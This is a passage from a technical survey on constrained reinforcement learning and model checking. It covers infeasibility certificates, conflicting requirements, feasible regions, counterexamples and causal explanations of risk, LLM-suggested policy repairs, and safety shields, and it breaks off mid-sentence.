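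$$\begin{aligned}x_1+x_2&\le 1&&\text{(weight 6)}\\-9x_1-6x_2&\le -8&&\text{(weight 1)}\\0.1x_1&\le 0.05&&\text{(weight 30)}\end{aligned}$$

The weighted left sides add up to 0 and the weighted right sides to $6-8+1.5=-0.5$, which gives $0\le -0.5$, which is impossible. The three weights are therefore a certificate of the conflict, and checking them takes only a few multiplications.

Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, work this out for MDPs of any finite size. A typical query is whether some policy can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 and run into an error with probability at most 0.2. They first turn every requirement into a lower bound, so that a risk of at most 0.05 becomes a probability of at least 0.95 of avoiding the harm. Requirement $i$ then says that the agent must reach a set $G_i$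 of final states with probability at least $\lambda_i$. A certificate that no policy meets all the requirements consists of a weight $z_i\ge 0$ for each requirement and a number $x(s)$ for each state such that

$$x(s)\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')+\sum_i z_i\,P(G_i\mid s,a)\;\text{ for all }s,a,\qquad x(s_{\text{start}})<\sum_i z_i\lambda_i,$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states in which the episode continues. The first condition makes $x(s)$ an upper bound on the weighted sum of success probabilities that any policy can achieve from $s$. The second says that at the start this bound is lower than the requirements demand. The result also covers policies that use randomness or remember the past.

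The authors' algorithm first looks for visit frequencies of a policy that meets the requirements. If none exist, it computes the weights instead. Both steps take polynomial time. The authors want certificates because model checkers have contained bugs. A policy alone is less convenient evidence because the user still has to compute its probabilities in the induced Markov chain.

A follow-up paper, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025), extends the certificates to requirements on behavior that never ends. For example, a server might have to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. The extension adds a step that finds the parts of the model where an agent can stay forever and determines which requirements it can satisfy together there. The time for this step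 grows exponentially with the number of requirements.

A requirement with weight 0 plays no role in the proof. If only one requirement has positive weight, no policy can meet that requirement, even without the others. For example, putting weight on the return alone is enough to prove that the target of 9.5 is unreachable. However, a certificate may also put weight on requirements that a shorter proof would not need.

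### Finding the smallest set of conflicting requirements

The deletion filter is a simple procedure that reduces the requirements to an irreducible infeasible set, a set that can't be satisfied as a whole but could be if any one requirement were removed. It removes one requirement at a time and tries to solve the linear program with those that remain. If there is still no solution, the filter discards the requirement for good. Otherwise, it puts the requirement back.

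Suppose the robot's designers add a third requirement, that the robot uses at most 5 units of battery charge on average. The short route uses 2 units and the long route 5. The filter proceeds as follows:

| Requirement removed | Can a policy meet the others? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return at least 8 | Yes, by taking the long route | Put back |
| Risk at most 0.05 | Yes, by taking the short route | Put back |
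| Battery use at most 5 | No | Discarded |

The remaining requirements on return and risk conflict with each other. The filter never removes the balance equations, because they describe the environment and cannot be waived. It therefore solves only one linear program per requirement, however many states the model has.

A task can contain more than one conflict. If the battery limit is 3, the robot has to take the short route with probability at least 2/3, which breaks the risk limit. The risk limit then conflicts with the return target and, separately, with the battery limit. The filter reports only one of these conflicts, depending on the order in which it removes requirements. If it removes the return target first, the other two requirements still contradict each other, so it discards the target and reports risk and battery. If it removes the battery limit first, it reports return and risk.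 If a designer reads the second report and lowers the return target to 7, the task is still unsolvable.

*A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009), a geometry paper, explains that one must remove at least one constraint from every irreducible infeasible set to make a system solvable, and that the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the size of the system. In the robot's case, changing the risk limit is enough because it belongs to both sets. A limit of 0.067 allows $p=2/3$, which gives a return of 8 and an average battery use of 3.

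Software already shows such sets to users. *Limeade* (2024) presents a tool that encodes a user's requirements for a molecule as constraints. If the user asks for a molecule with no rings that contains a benzene ring, the error message lists those two requirements. Another example has three requirements, any two of which are compatible: the molecule must have a bond between sulfur and nitrogen, it must have no single bond between them, and it must have no double bond between them. The tool computes the set only for models with at most 100,000 constraints because doing so takes a lot of computation. A program for an MDP has a balance equation for every state, so it can easily exceed that size, but the filter avoids most of this computation by testing only the requirements.

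All of this assumes that any policy is acceptable, including one that chooses at random. If the designers require a deterministic policy, the robot's best return within the risk limit drops from 7.5 to 6, and a target of 7 can no longer be met. The linear program cannot express such restrictions, but solvers for logical constraints can. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), a bug crawls over colored tiles, and a policy assigns a direction to each color. With the directions for yellow, red and blue fixed, a model checker computes that the bug cannot reach its target whatever it does on green tiles, so the three choices conflict with the goal. The algorithm then drops red from the explanation because the bug never gets to a red tile.

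A related method in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) tests whether a decision tree of a given shape can represent a given policy. If it can't, the solver returns a set of states whose actions no tree of that shape can reproduce together. This shows a designer which decisions are incompatible with a simple rule, but not whether the policy is safe.

### Multipliers as prices

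When the risk limit $d$ is between 0 and 0.1, the best return within the limit is $6+30d$, so each additional percentage point of allowed risk raises the best return by 0.3. The slope, 30, is the Lagrange multiplier of the risk limit. The designers can use it to calculate how far they would have to relax the limit. The target is 0.5 above the best return of 7.5, so they need $0.5/30\approx 0.017$ more risk, which again gives a limit of about 0.067. Above a limit of 0.1, the multiplier is 0 because the robot already takes the short route every time. The multiplier of the battery limit is also 0 because the best policy within the risk limit uses only 3.5 of the 5 units allowed.

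The multiplier measures only the effect of changing the requirement. A designer who prefers to change the river crossing has to solve the program again with a different probability of falling. If that probability drops from 0.1 to 0.08, a robot that takes the short route 62.5 percent of the time has a return of 8 and a risk of 0.05, so the conflict disappears.

Learning algorithms use the multiplier as a penalty. They subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, train the policy on the result, and adjust $\lambda$ according to how much the policy violates the limit:

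$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{risk}-0.05)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the risk is too high and falls when it is lower than necessary. The robot's penalty should settle at 30, where both routes have the same penalized value of 6. That tie is also a difficulty, because the penalty no longer determines how often the robot should take each route.

### Limits that apply in every state

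A policy that takes each route half the time meets the risk limit of 0.05 only on average, since half of its episodes carry a risk of 0.1 and the rest carry none. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to limits on averages because a self-driving car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, and a large average distance doesn't help if it crashes once. They instead require $h(s)\le 0$ in every state $s$ the agent visits, where $h(s)$ is a function that is positive if the state violates the safety constraint.

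Under such a constraint, a state can be safe now but make a later violation unavoidable, as when a car is going too fast to avoid a nearby wall. The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever, so it excludes these states.

Reachability analysis computes this region by working backward from the violations. Suppose a car is a whole number of cells away from a wall. In each step it can keep its speed or reduce it by one, and then it moves that many cells. All states without a crash start as candidates. The first round removes speed 2 at distance 0 and speed 3 at distance 0 or 1, because every action from those states leads to a crash in the next step. The second round removes speed 3 at distance 2, because braking takes the car to speed 2 at distance 0, which is no longer a candidate. For speeds up to 3, the third round removes nothing, so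 the remaining states form the feasible region, where a car at speed 3 is always at least 3 cells from the wall.

The same calculation can be written as an equation similar to Bellman's. Let $F^*(s)$ be the worst violation that the agent will encounter from $s$ if it acts as safely as possible. If actions have certain outcomes, then

$$F^*(s)=\max\{h(s),\;\min_a F^*(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The feasible region contains exactly the states with $F^*(s)\le 0$. If $h$ is the negative distance to the wall, the car at speed 3 and distance 2 has $F^*=1$, since even full braking takes it one cell too far.

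A grid calculation becomes impractical with many state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially. Researchers therefore train neural networks to satisfy the equation. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) explains an obstacle to this, using the opposite sign convention: repeated updates need not converge to the right solution. For a parked car that stays 5 cells from the wall, the equation reads $F=\max\{-5,F\}$, which every number from $-5$ upward satisfies. The remedy, which the paper takes from earlier work by Fisac and colleagues, is to add a discount factor:

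$$F(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\;\min_a F(s')\}.$$

The parked car now has the unique value $-5$.

However, discounting also makes distant violations look smaller. Suppose $h$ is $-1$ in every state until an unavoidable crash, and 1 from then on. With $k$ steps to go, the discounted value is $2\gamma^k-1$. For $\gamma=0.9$, this value is below zero when the crash is seven or more steps away, so the state counts as feasible even though the agent will crash. For $\gamma=0.99$, the error appears only when the crash is at least 69 steps away. A learned feasible region can therefore be too large even if the network solves its equation perfectly.

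### Infeasible for whom?

In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yang, Zheng and colleagues separate the constraint the real task imposes from the one an algorithm uses during optimization. An algorithm cannot check infinitely many future steps, so it replaces the real constraint with a condition on a few steps. They give two causes for this condition becoming impossible to satisfy, "imperfect policy solving" and "improper constraint design". In either case, the real constraint may still be satisfiable.

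Both causes of failure appear in an example where a vehicle that can brake at up to 10 meters per second squared has to stop before an obstacle. A policy trained for 50 steps drove into states from which it could no longer meet its condition, and training for 10,000 steps largely fixed the problem. A controller that planned ahead without a learned policy failed for the other reason. It braked too late because it checked the distance only a few steps into the future. With a longer horizon, it stopped in time.

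A condition can also be too strict. The tutorial's formula implies that a vehicle with speed $v$ can stop if its distance is at least $v^2/20$, which is 20 meters at 20 meters per second. One of the handmade conditions requires $kv^2$ instead. The two agree when $k=0.05$, but with $k=0.5$ the vehicle would need 200 meters. An engineer who relied on that condition would report a conflict when the vehicle had 100 meters to stop, even though it needs only 20.

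Yang and colleagues also prove that the feasible region of any policy lies within the largest feasible region, so a state where one policy fails can still be feasible. They add that neural networks make it practical to compute these regions for larger systems but often lack formal guarantees, and that methods for verifying the networks are themselves hard to scale.

Yu and colleagues use the reachability function for training. Where the state is feasible, their method maximizes the return subject to $F^\pi(s)\le 0$, with $F^\pi$ as the worst future violation under the current policy $\pi$. Where the state is infeasible, the method ignores the return and makes the violation as small as possible. Nobody knows the feasible region in advance, so the algorithm learns a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state and minimizes the average of

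$$-V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,F^\pi(s)$$

over the start states. In an infeasible state, $F^\pi(s)$ stays positive whatever the policy does, so $\lambda(s)$ grows without bound and the return no longer matters. In a feasible state, the multiplier can remain finite. The algorithm caps it at a large value to keep training stable.

The multipliers also show in which states the constraint seems impossible to satisfy, which is more specific than a single multiplier for the whole task. In tests on safe-control-gym and Safety-Gym, the method achieved competitive returns while respecting the constraints. But the convergence proof guarantees only a local optimum, so a huge multiplier doesn't prove that a state is infeasible. The theory also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. If the robot in the river example were never allowed to fall in, only the long route would remain, and no target above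 6 could be met.

### Safe states that cannot reach the goal

A feasible state may still be useless for the task. The robot locked in room 0, for example, is safe forever but never reaches room 1. In *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that "a considerable part" of the feasible states in goal-reaching tasks is useless in this way, and that agents waste much of their training exploring these states. The proportion varies by task.

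Their method learns a value for each state. The value is $\gamma^{N_g}$ if the policy reaches the goal after $N_g$ steps without a violation, $-\gamma^{N_c}$ if it violates the constraint after $N_c$ steps, before reaching the goal, and 0 if it stays safe but never reaches the goal. Once the value is positive, the method allows only actions that keep it positive. In experiments that included the Frozen Lake grid, two classical control tasks and Safety-Gym, the method needed fewer samples than the methods it was compared with and had similar or better performance without loss of safety.

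Qin and colleagues note that the states from which some policy reaches the goal safely are a subset of those that are feasible, meaning some policy can stay safe from them, and from which the goal can be reached. Safety and the goal conflict in the rest of the larger set, where one policy can stay safe and another can reach the goal, but no policy can do both. To find these states, an engineer would separately compute the feasible states, the states from which the goal can be reached, and the states from which it can be reached safely, then remove the third set from the overlap of the first two.

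### Why a growing multiplier is not proof

Without a model, engineers have to judge from the training record. If a multiplier keeps growing or a policy keeps breaking its limit, they may conclude that the requirements contradict each other, and a conflict can produce both symptoms. Suppose the robot's designers enter the return target as a second constraint with its own multiplier. With weights of $c$ on the return and $30c$ on the risk, every policy leaves a weighted violation of $0.5c$. This violation increases with the weights, so nothing stops the multipliers from growing.

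Usually, though, the algorithm maximizes the return and treats only the safety limits as constraints. The designers then can't tell from the multiplier that the return target of 8 conflicts with the safety limit of 0.05. If training succeeds, the multiplier stays near 30 and the average return is 7.5. They notice the conflict only when they compare that return with their target.

Conversely, a multiplier can grow even when there is no conflict. Suppose the long route requires a series of precise moves that the robot never discovers. The robot's risk stays at 0.1, and every update increases the multiplier by $0.05\eta$. The record would look the same if the long route did not exist.

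The robot can also break the limit repeatedly when the task is solvable and the learner is otherwise perfect. While the penalty is below 30, the robot takes the short route and breaks the limit. Once the penalty exceeds 30, it switches to the long route, the penalty falls, and the cycle repeats. Qin and colleagues say such oscillations occur because the multiplier guarantees nothing about the policies produced during training. A random mixture of all the policies from the run can still meet the limit, even though many of them break it individually.

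Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, give an even simpler example without multipliers. An agent chooses between actions L and R, and always choosing R is safe. While the agent follows R, taking L once also looks safe, so it switches to L. But always taking L exceeds the risk limit, so it switches back to R, and L looks safe again. One fix is to remember every earlier test and allow L only if it passed them all. In the example, the agent then stays with R from the third round on. However, if the early risk estimates are wrong, the agent may exclude a safe action, and a solvable task can look unsolvable.

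Tasks with little slack, the margin $\zeta$ by which some policy can satisfy the constraint, are especially hard to tell from conflicts. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) analyzes an algorithm that has to satisfy its constraint exactly. The number of samples that guarantees success grows with $1/\zeta^2$, so half the slack takes about four times the data. The algorithm's multiplier can also rise as high as $8/\zeta$, so with a slack of 0.01 it can reach 800 even though the task is solvable.

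Allowing a tolerance on the safety limits can hide a conflict with the reward target. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a guarantee for policies that may miss each constraint by up to $\varepsilon$, and the number of samples needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a tolerance of 0.02, a robot with a return of 8 and a risk of 0.067 would pass, although no policy with that return meets the stated risk limit of 0.05.

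Proving a conflict requires a certificate or another bound on all policies. Without such a bound, engineers can at least test the learner by loosening the limits until they know that a solution exists. For example, with a risk limit of 0.2, the short route meets both of the robot's requirements. If training still fails at that limit, the problem is in the learner, and its failure at 0.05 isn't evidence of a conflict.

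## Which states and transitions push a policy over its risk limit?

When a safe policy exists but the trained one still breaks its risk limit, engineers need to know where the excess risk comes from. Suppose a robot has to cross a river, and its policy picks one of three bridges at random. Each bridge may collapse under the robot:

| Bridge | Chance that the policy takes it | Chance that it collapses | Contribution to the total risk | Total risk if this bridge were safe |
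|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The total risk is 0.122, so the policy violates a limit of 0.1.

### Why one bad path is not enough

If the requirement is that the robot never falls into the river, a single path that ends there shows that the policy breaks it. A limit of 0.1 on the probability of falling allows some bad paths. The path over C has a probability of 0.06, so the policy would meet the limit if no other path ended in the river. A counterexample to a probability limit is therefore a set of bad paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. The paths over C and A form such a set, since their probabilities add up to 0.11.

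Many sets of paths can qualify, so researchers look for one that is easy to read. Debbi (2016), in *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models*, calls a counterexample most indicative if it has the fewest paths possible and, among sets of that size, the highest total probability. In his example, the limit is 0.5 and five bad paths have probabilities 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. No two of them together exceed the limit. The paths with probabilities 0.25, 0.15 and 0.12 exceed it with a total of 0.52, but the three most probable paths total 0.60, so they form the most indicative counterexample.

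An algorithm collects bad paths from most to least probable until their total probability passes the limit. This is a k-shortest-paths problem, like finding several alternative routes in a route planner. Each transition with probability $p$ gets the length $-\ln p$. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding lengths, so the most probable path is the shortest. The paths through C, A and B have lengths 2.81, 3.00 and 4.42. With a limit of 0.1, the search stops after the second path because the first two have a total probability of about 0.11.

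### Loops and subsystems

A list of paths can become too long to read when the policy can repeat a step. Suppose a robot waits on a slippery bank for a bridge to open. At each step, it slips into the river with probability 0.001, the bridge opens with probability 0.001, and otherwise the robot keeps waiting. The robot has a 50 percent chance of slipping before the bridge opens. Showing that this exceeds a risk limit of 0.4 takes the 804 most probable paths into the river, which differ only in how long the robot waits. If the risk must instead be strictly below 0.5, no finite list can show the violation, because the probabilities of its paths always add up to less than 0.5.

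The same problem appeared in tests of *The COMICS Tool* (2012), a program that computes counterexamples for Markov chains. On a model of a contract-signing protocol, the shortest-path method was the fastest but returned "a huge number of paths". One remedy is to group similar paths. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) groups paths that differ only inside loops, and describes related work that summarizes groups with regular expressions. The single pattern "wait any number of times, then slip" then covers all 804 paths.

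A critical subsystem is a subset of the Markov chain's states that is enough to exceed the risk limit, so there is no need to list paths. Transitions to states outside the subset are redirected to a harmless end state. This can only lower the risk, so if the subsystem exceeds the limit, the whole chain does too. For the waiting robot, a single state with its loop and its transition into the river is enough.

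An integer program finds the smallest such subsystem. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, give a version that, for a Markov chain, amounts to

$$\begin{aligned}\min\;&\sum_s\sigma(s)\\ \text{subject to}\;&z(s)\le P(s,\text{harm})+\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,z(s')\quad\text{for every state }s,\\&0\le z(s)\le\sigma(s),\quad\sigma(s)\in\{0,1\},\quad z(s_{\text{start}})\ge\lambda.\end{aligned}$$

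The variable $\sigma(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is in the subsystem, and $z(s)$ is a lower bound on the risk from $s$, computed using only the states in the subsystem. The threshold $\lambda$ is just above the risk limit. For the three bridges and a limit of 0.1, the program keeps the start, A and C, with $z(A)=0.1$, $z(C)=0.3$ and $z(s_{\text{start}})=0.5\cdot 0.1+0.2\cdot 0.3=0.11$. The method assumes that every episode eventually ends. Otherwise, a state that only leads back to itself would satisfy $z\le z$ for any value, so $z$ might not be a valid lower bound on the risk.

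### Small witnesses are hard to find

Like the weights that prove a conflict between requirements, the numbers $z(s)$ are a certificate derived from Farkas' lemma. Funke and colleagues prove that the states with nonzero entries in such a certificate always form a subsystem that exceeds the limit. The smallest subsystem therefore corresponds to the certificate with the most zeros, which is always at a corner of the region that the inequalities define. A machine can check the certificate by testing each inequality, whereas checking a subsystem without a certificate means computing its risk from scratch. The subsystem is useful to an engineer because it contains the risky part of the model.

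Deciding whether a subsystem with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without loops, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. The proof reduces the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a given number of points that are all connected to each other, to this one. The problem can be solved efficiently if the chain is a tree, where only one path leads to each state. The three bridges example is a tree, but most policies can reach the same state by several paths.

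A less ambitious goal is to find a subsystem that exceeds the limit but would no longer do so if any part were removed. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show that a simple algorithm finds one in polynomial time, although finding the smallest is NP-complete. With a limit of 0.05, the smallest counterexample is the path through C, but an algorithm that tries to delete C first keeps A and B, whose total of 0.062 also exceeds the limit.

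Funke and colleagues also offer a heuristic that solves a series of ordinary linear programs. The first program minimizes the sum of all entries. The next weights each entry by the reciprocal of its previous value, which pushes small entries to zero. Repeating this once made the subsystems smaller, and further rounds changed little. On two Markov chain benchmarks, the exact integer program exceeded the 30-minute limit in almost every test. The heuristic's running time did not depend on the threshold, while COMICS took longer as the threshold rose and failed at the higher thresholds on a file-transfer model with 15,875 states. But the heuristic gives no guarantee about size, and a higher threshold sometimes produced a smaller subsystem, which could not happen if the results were the smallest possible. The tool *SWITSS* (2020) includes both the exact and the heuristic computation.

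### Sufficient evidence is not yet a cause

The path over C has a probability above the limit of 0.05, so it proves the violation on its own. Making C safe still leaves a risk of 0.062, because the paths over A and B together also exceed the limit. A repair has to break every counterexample, so if the engineers can only make bridges safe, they have to fix C and at least one of A and B. Making A and C safe reduces the risk to 0.012, and making B and C safe reduces it to exactly 0.05.

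Debbi's definition of a cause can hide this problem. He calls a fact about a state critical if changing it would make the counterexample invalid. A fact that becomes critical only after $k$ other changes has responsibility $1/(k+1)$. With the path over C as the counterexample, the collapse of C is critical and gets the highest responsibility, 1. The policy would still violate the limit without that collapse, which is what matters to the engineers, but the definition tests only whether the counterexample remains valid. Applying the formula to the whole model instead gives each bridge a responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one suitable repair elsewhere, so the engineers still can't tell which to repair first.

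The Shapley value, a method from economics for dividing a joint profit, separates the bridges better. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* explains, it averages what a participant adds to each possible group of others. Suppose the engineers repair the bridges one at a time in a random order, and credit goes to the repair that brings the risk down to 0.05. C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B get it in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. A and B have equal values, although A contributes four times as much risk, because repairing either one is enough once C is safe. If the score is instead the amount of risk removed, the Shapley values are the contributions in the table.

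Another approach is to find the states that make harm more likely. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) defines a cause as something that happens before its effect and raises its probability. An extended version, *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022), distinguishes strict causes, where every state in the set has to raise the probability, from global causes, where only the set as a whole has to.

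For the three-bridge policy, the risk on C is 0.30, above the average of 0.122, so C is a strict cause. A accounts for 41 percent of all falls, but it isn't a strict cause because its risk of 0.10 is below the average. The set of A and C is a global cause, since a robot that takes A or C falls with probability $0.11/0.7\approx 0.157$, which is also above the average. Strict causes are useful to an engineer who wants to know which states to avoid, while global causes suit a monitor that can't distinguish certain states, such as a camera that shows the robot leaving for A or C but not which one.

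The extended version also measures how well a cause predicts the effect. Recall is the share of harmful episodes that pass through the cause, and precision is the share of episodes passing through the cause that end in harm. C has a recall of 0.49 and a precision of 0.30. Adding A raises recall to 0.90 but lowers precision to 0.157. The f-score, the harmonic mean of the two, falls from 0.37 to 0.27, so C alone is the better cause by that measure.

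For an MDP, the definition requires a cause to raise the risk under every policy. C doesn't qualify, because a policy that always takes C has a risk of 0.30 whether or not we know the robot is on C. To explain a particular policy, we therefore have to apply the definition to the Markov chain it induces, which also makes the computation easier. In a Markov chain, checking either kind of cause and finding the strict cause with the best f-score both take polynomial time, but finding the global cause with the best recall remains NP-hard.

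None of these measures explains a particular accident. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives a method for explaining one in systems without probabilities. It fixes the moves along the failed run, allows different moves from a group of states, and tests whether those moves can prevent the violation. It then uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility among the states. A state can matter for one accident but add little to the policy's overall risk. For example, if the robot fell from B, then B matters for that accident, although it contributes less than a tenth of the risk.

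### Describing a dangerous strategy in a few rules

Even a small subsystem may contain hundreds of states. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues instead describe the choices that lead to the error in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015). They start with an MDP, such as a model of a network protocol, and compute a strategy (policy) that reaches the error with nearly the highest possible probability. Then they train a decision tree to distinguish the actions this strategy may take from those it avoids.

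The tree should be accurate where it matters most, so each state gets an importance, defined as

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s)=\Pr(\text{the run visits }s\mid\text{the run reaches the error}).$$

For a single state, this equals recall, which is 0.49 for C, 0.41 for A and 0.10 for B. The method estimates importance from 10,000 simulated runs that reach the error and repeats the examples from important states more often in the training data. It then prunes the tree as far as possible while keeping the probability of the error within about 1 percent of the optimum.

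One model describes a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses. The strategy that leads to an unresolved address conflict covers 60,463 states when written as a list. A binary decision diagram, a standard compressed format, needs 409 nodes to represent it, and the decision tree needs 7. Brázdil and colleagues saw from the tree that a conflict can persist if a device detects it too late. For another model, in which two users share two resources and there are roughly $10^{13}$ states, the tree has 19 nodes. It shows that one command sometimes grants a user access to a resource at the wrong time. The violation happens only after a later command, which Brázdil and colleagues describe as a common type of bug.

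These trees describe a worst case that the tool computed, not a trained policy. The same procedure should work for a trained policy's choices, weighted by their importance in the chain the policy induces. But a tree may not be accurate for a complicated network. The 1 percent tolerance applies to the total probability of the error, so the tree can still be wrong about individual rare states.

### From a trained network to its risky decisions

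Applying these methods to a neural network requires the Markov chain that the network induces. COOL-MC builds this chain by querying the network state by state. It adds only the next states that the chosen actions can reach, which can make the chain much smaller than the MDP (*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, 2026). It then passes the chain to Storm.

For the bridge-maintenance policy, *COOL-MC* reports a failure probability of 3.55 percent. A model checker can also show where such a figure comes from. If an episode ends as soon as harm occurs, then

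$$\text{risk}=\sum_s n(s)\,P(s,\text{harm}),$$

where $n(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. The robot on the slippery bank waits 500 steps on average, and $500\cdot 0.001=0.5$. Sorting the terms of the sum shows which final transitions contribute most. The result can also feed other analyses: *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, uses model checking to label states before it examines the network's neurons.

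Large environments may produce a chain that is too big to build, or no finite chain at all. *COOL-MC* proposes writing a smaller model that captures the essential structure of the environment and using it to debug policies trained at any scale. A bad decision found this way is worth investigating, but the computed risk applies only to the small model, and the model checker cannot find failures in situations that the model leaves out.

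### Asking a language model for a safer action

A counterexample identifies risky behavior but does not include alternative actions. Sending the robot over B instead of C would lower the total risk from 0.122 to 0.07, and sending it over B every time would lower it to 0.04. Finding such changes requires evaluating actions that the current policy does not take.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, used a large language model to generate the alternative actions. They trained a policy for a cleaning robot that must move between rooms, clean them and recharge its battery. After building and checking the induced chain, they extracted every state-action pair that could lead directly to a violation. For each pair, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the environment and asked what went wrong, and it returned an explanation and another action. In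 one example, the robot left a dirty room that nobody else was cleaning, and the suggested action was to clean it. They then replaced the original actions in those states with the suggested ones and checked the modified policy with Storm.

Gross and Spieker compared two versions, one with a description in plain language and one with the formal model's source code, against a baseline that always took the policy's second choice:

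| Violation | Original policy | Plain description | Source code | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The language model had a clear advantage only for energy. In the other three cases, the second choice did as well as the better of the two versions and required no language model. The checks after each repair showed that two of the repairs had made the policy worse. Results also depended heavily on the wording. With a description written specifically for the energy problem, the risk fell to 0.265.

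Gross and Spieker also read the first 44 explanations for the energy violation and judged about three quarters of them sensible, though they acknowledge that this judgment may be subjective. An explanation can be sensible without identifying the cause of the excess risk, so the second model check is stronger evidence, but that check covers only the four risks. They do not report how much reward the repaired policy earned, and a robot can avoid some violations by doing less work.

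The method's main limitation is that it repairs only the last action before a violation. When a car at speed 3 is two cells from a wall, for example, changing that action is too late. The faulty command in the resource-sharing model also acted before the final step. One could find such mistakes by working backward through the chain and testing alternatives in earlier states, but the number of pairs to examine would grow quickly. Gross and Spieker also treat all extracted pairs alike. An engineer with limited time could start with those that contribute most to the risk.

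### Training on counterexamples

Counterexamples can also help during training, before there is a finished policy or a model. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023), the agent explores while a statistical test monitors how often it enters unsafe states. When the test indicates that the risk probably exceeds the limit, the agent stops exploring and practices in simulation.

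The simulation comes from the agent's own experience. An algorithm divides the states visited so far into boxes, so that every known unsafe state lies in a box marked unsafe. These boxes may also contain safe states, up to a set rate. The recorded episodes provide estimates of the transition probabilities between boxes. In one grid world, this grouping reduced 3,200 states to 30.

An integer program then finds small parts of this model, called counterexamples, in which some policy breaks the limit. It prioritizes actions with high Q-values, the agent's learned estimates of $Q^*(s,a)$, because the agent is most likely to choose them. Running the program again without the actions it has already used produces different counterexamples. The agent trains inside these counterexamples and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, which lowers the values of the actions that led there.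 Depending on the environment, each practice phase used an average of 6 to 21 counterexamples, and solving the program took an average of 0.08 to 3.87 seconds.

Ji and Filieri report that the share of safe episodes during exploration rose by an average of 40.3 percent compared with standard learning algorithms, and by 29.1 percent compared with an earlier method that adjusts rewards using a logical formula and ran in only two of the four environments. Both figures are relative, and much of the gain comes from one environment. In the grid world with 3,200 states, the share rose from 0.299 to 0.572. In a Mars rover simulation, it rose from 0.681 to 0.775, while the reward fell from 0.947 to 0.86. The shares cover all of training, including early episodes before the agent had discovered the dangers, so they do not measure the risk of the final policy.

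The method's convergence result guarantees that learning eventually reaches a policy that both earns the highest possible reward and meets the safety limit, if one exists. If none exists, the Q-values may oscillate, much as a multiplier can. In the earlier example of a short and a long route, exploration raises the value of the risky short route because it has the higher return, and practice on the counterexample lowers it again.

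An agent can settle on an unsafe policy even if the long route meets every requirement, because the algorithm maximizes reward. Ji and Filieri write that in this case their method may reduce failures during exploration but will not stop the agent from settling on the unsafe policy in the long run. They suggest relaxing the risk limit or deciding whether reward or safety matters more. Limiting how often the agent can practice on the same counterexample favors reward. Favoring safety is harder, because practice only lowers the values of dangerous actions without ruling them out.

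## How does a safety shield explain the actions it blocks?

A shield rules out dangerous actions altogether, unlike training on counterexamples. Before each step, it looks up the current state in a table computed from a model and gives the agent a list of actions with acceptable risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning for requirements that the agent must never violate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to environments where some risk is unavoidable.

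A car may stay in its lane because its policy chose to or because its shield blocked the lane change. The shield's table lists which actions are allowed but not why. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives the reasons.

### How the shield decides

The model is an MDP that includes only what matters for safety, so it can leave out the rewards. From it, a model checker computes two kinds of risk over the next $h$ steps, where $h$ may be infinite. The risk of a state is the probability of a violation under the safest policy. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

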